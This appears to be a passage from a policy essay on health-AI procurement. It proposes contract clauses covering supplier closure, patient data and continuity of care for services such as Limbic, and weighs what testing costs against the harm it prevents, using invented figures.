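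According to its listing, Limbic removes its service free of charge and can export data in common formats. However, it keeps product data for five years before reviewing whether it still needs them. It handles extraction requests through a process designed for individuals who want their own records, which is unsuitable for transferring the records of thousands of patients. It guarantees to keep system logs for only 12 months, while a patient in England normally has three years to bring an injury claim.

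The following clauses would deal with most of these problems:

1. **Warning.** The supplier gives 180 days' notice before closing the service, and tells the authority within two working days if it has less than six months' money left.
2. **Continuity.** The supplier keeps the service running for 90 days after notice or insolvency. If it stops paying its hosting or AI model companies, the authority may pay them directly.
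3. **Handover.** Before closure, the supplier gives each patient's clinician a summary of treatment so far, any recent warning signs and the date on which any medicine runs out.
4. **Regular copies.** The supplier sends the authority a full copy of patient records and decision logs every month, in a format that ordinary record systems can read. The authority keeps them long enough for patients to bring a claim.
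5. **No sale.** The supplier may not sell, license or transfer patient data, or use them to train other products. This applies equally to a sale of the company and to insolvency.
6. **Deletion.** Within 30 days of the end of the contract, the supplier and its subcontractors delete their copies and certify that they have done so.

The second clause is the most likely to fail, because a bankrupt company may have no engineers left to keep the software safe. For prescriptions, the authority also needs a clinic that has agreed in advance to take over renewals. For therapy, it needs a workbook or human service that patients can use immediately.

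### What the safeguards cost

Testing an agent delays help for people who have none. Suppose the invented harm rates given at the start are yearly figures, and that one in five of 10,000 users would otherwise go untreated. Over a year, 140 people would come to serious harm without the agent and 100 with it, so a six-month delay would lead to 20 more cases of serious harm.

If the agent's true rate of harm were 2% instead of 1%, however, it would harm 200 people a year, 60 more than having no agent. If nobody noticed for three years, that would mean 180 extra cases of harm. On these figures, six months of testing that would reveal the problem is worthwhile if the chance of the agent being this harmful is more than 10%. For a drug or exercise that can do little damage, the case for a long delay is much weaker, and much of the work can happen before launch through shadow testing.

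The paperwork also favours big companies. Midlands Partnership's three-year contract for Limbic Access is worth about £121,000, so a separate £60,000 evaluation would cost about half as much as the contract itself. American suppliers also face different rules in each state. Tanner reports that 22 states had enacted 33 laws on health AI by the end of July. Public bodies can reduce this burden by sharing one evaluation and repeating only the checks that depend on local patients and staff. In 2025 the British government announced an "innovator passport" so that products that have passed assessment in one part of the NHS don't have to start again in another.

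For a low-risk use, such as renewing an antihistamine or setting exercises between therapy sessions, an authority can reasonably drop the separate trial, the 180 days' notice and the guarantee of 90 days' continued service. If the service ends, patients can still go to a pharmacy or their therapist. A shared evaluation and a small monthly sample of cases would be enough.

The authority should keep the declarations of interest, the named version, the ban on selling data, the monthly copies and the right to end the contract without giving a reason. These terms cost little and don't keep patients waiting. It should also keep the flat fee per request rather than pay for each completed renewal. A company that starts with antihistamines will probably ask to add riskier drugs, and by then a fee for each completed renewal would be much harder to remove.
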